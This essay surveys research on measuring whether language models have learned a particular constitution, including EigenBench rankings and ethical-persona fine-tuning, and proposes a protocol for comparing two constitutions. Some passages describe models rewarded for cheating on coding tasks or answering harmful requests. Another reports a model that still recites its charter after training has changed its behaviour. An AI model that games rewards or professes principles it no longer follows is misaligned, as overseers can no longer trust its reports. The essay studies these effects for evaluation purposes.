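Even a high score for the pair might reflect only their style. Maiya and colleagues say character training changes manner more than content. For instance, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all decline to help, each in its own voice. The classifier also has no label for an ordinary assistant, so when an answer no longer shows the trained character, it still has to be given one of the 11 character labels. If the classifier tends to label such answers "loving", the loving character will appear to remain even when the model has lost it.

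### Ranking models against a constitution

A developer can also ask which of several models fits a constitution best. In Chang, Piff and colleagues' *EigenBench* (2025), the models judge one another. Each model answers everyday questions, mostly from the forum Reddit, without seeing the constitution. Another model reads the constitution and two anonymous answers, and decides which answer fits better or declares a tie. From these decisions, the researchers estimate how often each judge would prefer each model, which they call the judge's trust in that model. The final score gives more weight to judges that themselves score well:

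score of model *j* = sum over judges *i* of (score of *i* × trust of *i* in *j*)

The circular definition has a single solution, which a computer can find by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing. The researchers then convert them to an Elo scale on which 1500 is an equal share of the trust. Giving high scorers more weight assumes that models which fit a constitution are also better at judging it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may hold for kindness but fail for a trait like plain speaking.

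They scored eight models on three constitutions.

| Model | Universal kindness | Deep ecology | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1530 | 1505 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1526 | 1452 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1482 | 1520 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1603 | 1439 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1450 | 1505 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1426 | 1529 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1435 | 1516 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1472 | 1514 |

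Judges might simply prefer clearer and more thoughtful answers, whatever the constitution says. A score would then have two parts:

score = general quality of the answers + fit with this constitution

A model's general quality is the same in every column. If models differed little in how well they fit each constitution, all three constitutions would produce the same ranking, and a high score on any of them would be almost no evidence about values. The table rules out the extreme version of this explanation, because the rankings for kindness and conservatism have a correlation of −0.43, and those for ecology and conservatism have a correlation of −0.77.

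Kindness and deep ecology, however, have a correlation of 0.69. They are the most similar of the three constitutions, since both include concern for all living beings. The correlation could come from these shared values or from general quality, and eight models are too few to tell which. The two constitutions are still not very similar, because deep ecology also includes support for a smaller human population and lower energy use, which a kind person might well reject.

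Chang and colleagues varied the wording of one constitution, the conservative one, by having five models each write a version from the same ten principles. They then scored all five models on every version. No model's score had a standard deviation of more than 16 points across the versions. This is some evidence that the test is reliable when only the wording changes, though the same five models span only 24 points on conservatism in the main table, so a shift of 16 could change their order. Scores should also change when the values do. A libertarian constitution would test this, because it would share the conservative one's support for private property and limits on power but not its respect for custom.

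The study also includes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Maiya and colleagues trained on their loving constitution. It scored 1573 on that constitution, compared with 1426 for the original model. A version that only had the constitution in its prompt scored 1579. Chang and colleagues take this as support for both the training method and their own test, but they compare the trained model only with a baseline. If the flourishing version scored 1565 on the loving constitution, only 8 of the 147 points would be due to the choice of constitution.

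### Constitutions tested against one another

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come much closer to the comparison needed to support a claim of specificity. They wrote four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-based and "subordinate" (for an assistant that defers to human authority). They trained a separate copy of the same Mistral 7B model on each, using the same method and prompts, with 1,000 examples per copy. Half the examples were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were responses to harmful requests, and another model had revised these responses to fit that copy's constitution.

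All four copies became much safer than the original model, which answered more than 90% of harmful requests unsafely. A safety test could not have shown which constitution a copy had learned, because all four call for similar responses to such requests. The researchers therefore asked each copy whether it agreed with 360 statements, 90 for each outlook. One statement was that moral rules come first even when breaking them would do less harm.

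Each copy's score was the sum of two rankings, each worth one to four points, so totals could range from 2 to 8. The first ranked the copy's own outlook among the four outlooks it was tested on, and the second ranked the copy among the four models on that outlook. A repeat of the experiment used narrower training, in which all the harmful requests came from a single category.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
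|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The rankings don't reflect the size of the differences, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one. The original model already tended to agree with the virtue-based statements, which makes the score on them less impressive. The subordinate copy scored low partly because it hedged. After broad training, it explicitly disagreed with the expected answers on deference only 5% of the time.

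The results for the other two theories are the most informative. Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the opposite. A general shift toward good behaviour or moral language can't produce changes in opposite directions. Xu and Sun's steering vectors barely separated the same two theories, so Del Pinal and colleagues' result is some evidence that fine-tuning can separate them better than a single vector. But the tests were different, and agreeing with a general statement about moral rules is easier than applying the theory consistently to a new dilemma.

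#### The same rules for different reasons

Constitutions can be even more similar. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and a preference for American companies. One gave no reason for the rules. In another, the rules bound the model because the constitution assigned them. The third derived every rule except the preference for American companies from the interests of the United States.

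When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with the patriotic reasons cited benefits to America, so a test of stated reasons would separate the two. But when the researchers later rewarded the models for breaking the rules, by answering harmful requests or cheating on coding tasks, they found little consistent difference between the constitutions in the models' responses. Each constitution had only one character-training run, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. A developer with these results could claim that the model had learned to give one constitution's reasons, but not that those reasons guided its behaviour.

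### What later training leaves behind

Companies often teach a model values partway through training, then train it at length on reasoning, coding and other tasks. Testing the model before this later training ends may reveal a character that the finished model no longer has.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examined this with a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, the stage before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training.

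On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the first best and the second worst. On most tests of ordinary chat, the first two copies performed about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third, which had read neither set. On tests of longer tasks, all three had similar average scores. A developer who compared only the first and third copies in chat would have credited the good examples, although the bad examples worked about as well. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

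According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Kutasov and colleagues reported in 2026 that documents about a constitution improved behaviour on new tasks, and that the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning.

The stress test's results depended heavily on the later fine-tuning data. The researchers taught models to assign trading crews either by a charter, which shares work out fairly, or by the lowest cost. As in the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the low-cost model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of each model's fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the other motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%.

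The charter model still recited and endorsed its charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who tested it by asking about its principles would have missed the change. The type of training also mattered. In a separate experiment, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

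A model can also lose parts of the same constitution at different rates. In Khursheed and colleagues' models, a preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later reinforcement learning, while the preference for America often weakened, even when the training rewarded following the constitution. An overall adherence score could hide the loss of the articles that distinguish a constitution from its rivals.

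### A protocol for comparing two constitutions

A developer can combine the best parts of these studies to show that a model follows its own constitution rather than a similar one by a rival company.

1. **Find the disagreements.** List the situations in which the two documents call for different actions or reasons, and choose the smallest difference that would matter in use. Do both before testing.
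2. **Write the questions.** *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers a useful format. Each of its 678 questions has four defensible answers, and only one fits the constitution. The wrong answers there break an article of that constitution, so the developer should make one of them the answer that the rival document requires.
3. **Check the answer key.** Ask people who know both documents to match the answers to them without seeing the key. Three judge models in Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025) agreed only moderately about which answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Remove questions on which a document is unclear.
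4. **Train a matched pair.** Train one model on each constitution under matched conditions, take both through every later stage of training, and repeat the process several times. If that costs too much, use a smaller model and limit the claim to it.
5. **Test the finished models without showing them either document.** As a positive control, also test the original model with each constitution in its prompt.

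Suppose the answers come out as follows, averaged over several training runs.

| Model | Own constitution's answer | Rival's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Trained on own constitution | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Trained on rival's constitution | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Original, own constitution in the prompt | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Original, rival's constitution in the prompt | 10% | 84% | 6% |

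The specificity of the pair, calculated as before, is

specificity = (62 − 41 + 43 − 24) ÷ 2 = 20 points

The same calculation gives 78 points for the prompted models, so the questions can separate the documents well. Training had about a quarter of the effect of direct instruction. If the developer had set a margin of 10 points and the 90% interval runs from 12 to 28, the training had a useful specific effect. If the gap had been 45 points before the last stage of training, the developer would also know that this stage removed most of the effect.

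The developer should also report the gap on a sample of ordinary requests. If it is only 2 points, most users would hardly notice which constitution the model had learned. Testing the rival company's released model costs less than training the second copy, but it is not a substitute, because the two companies' models differ in data, size and training as well as constitution, and any of these could produce a 20-point gap.
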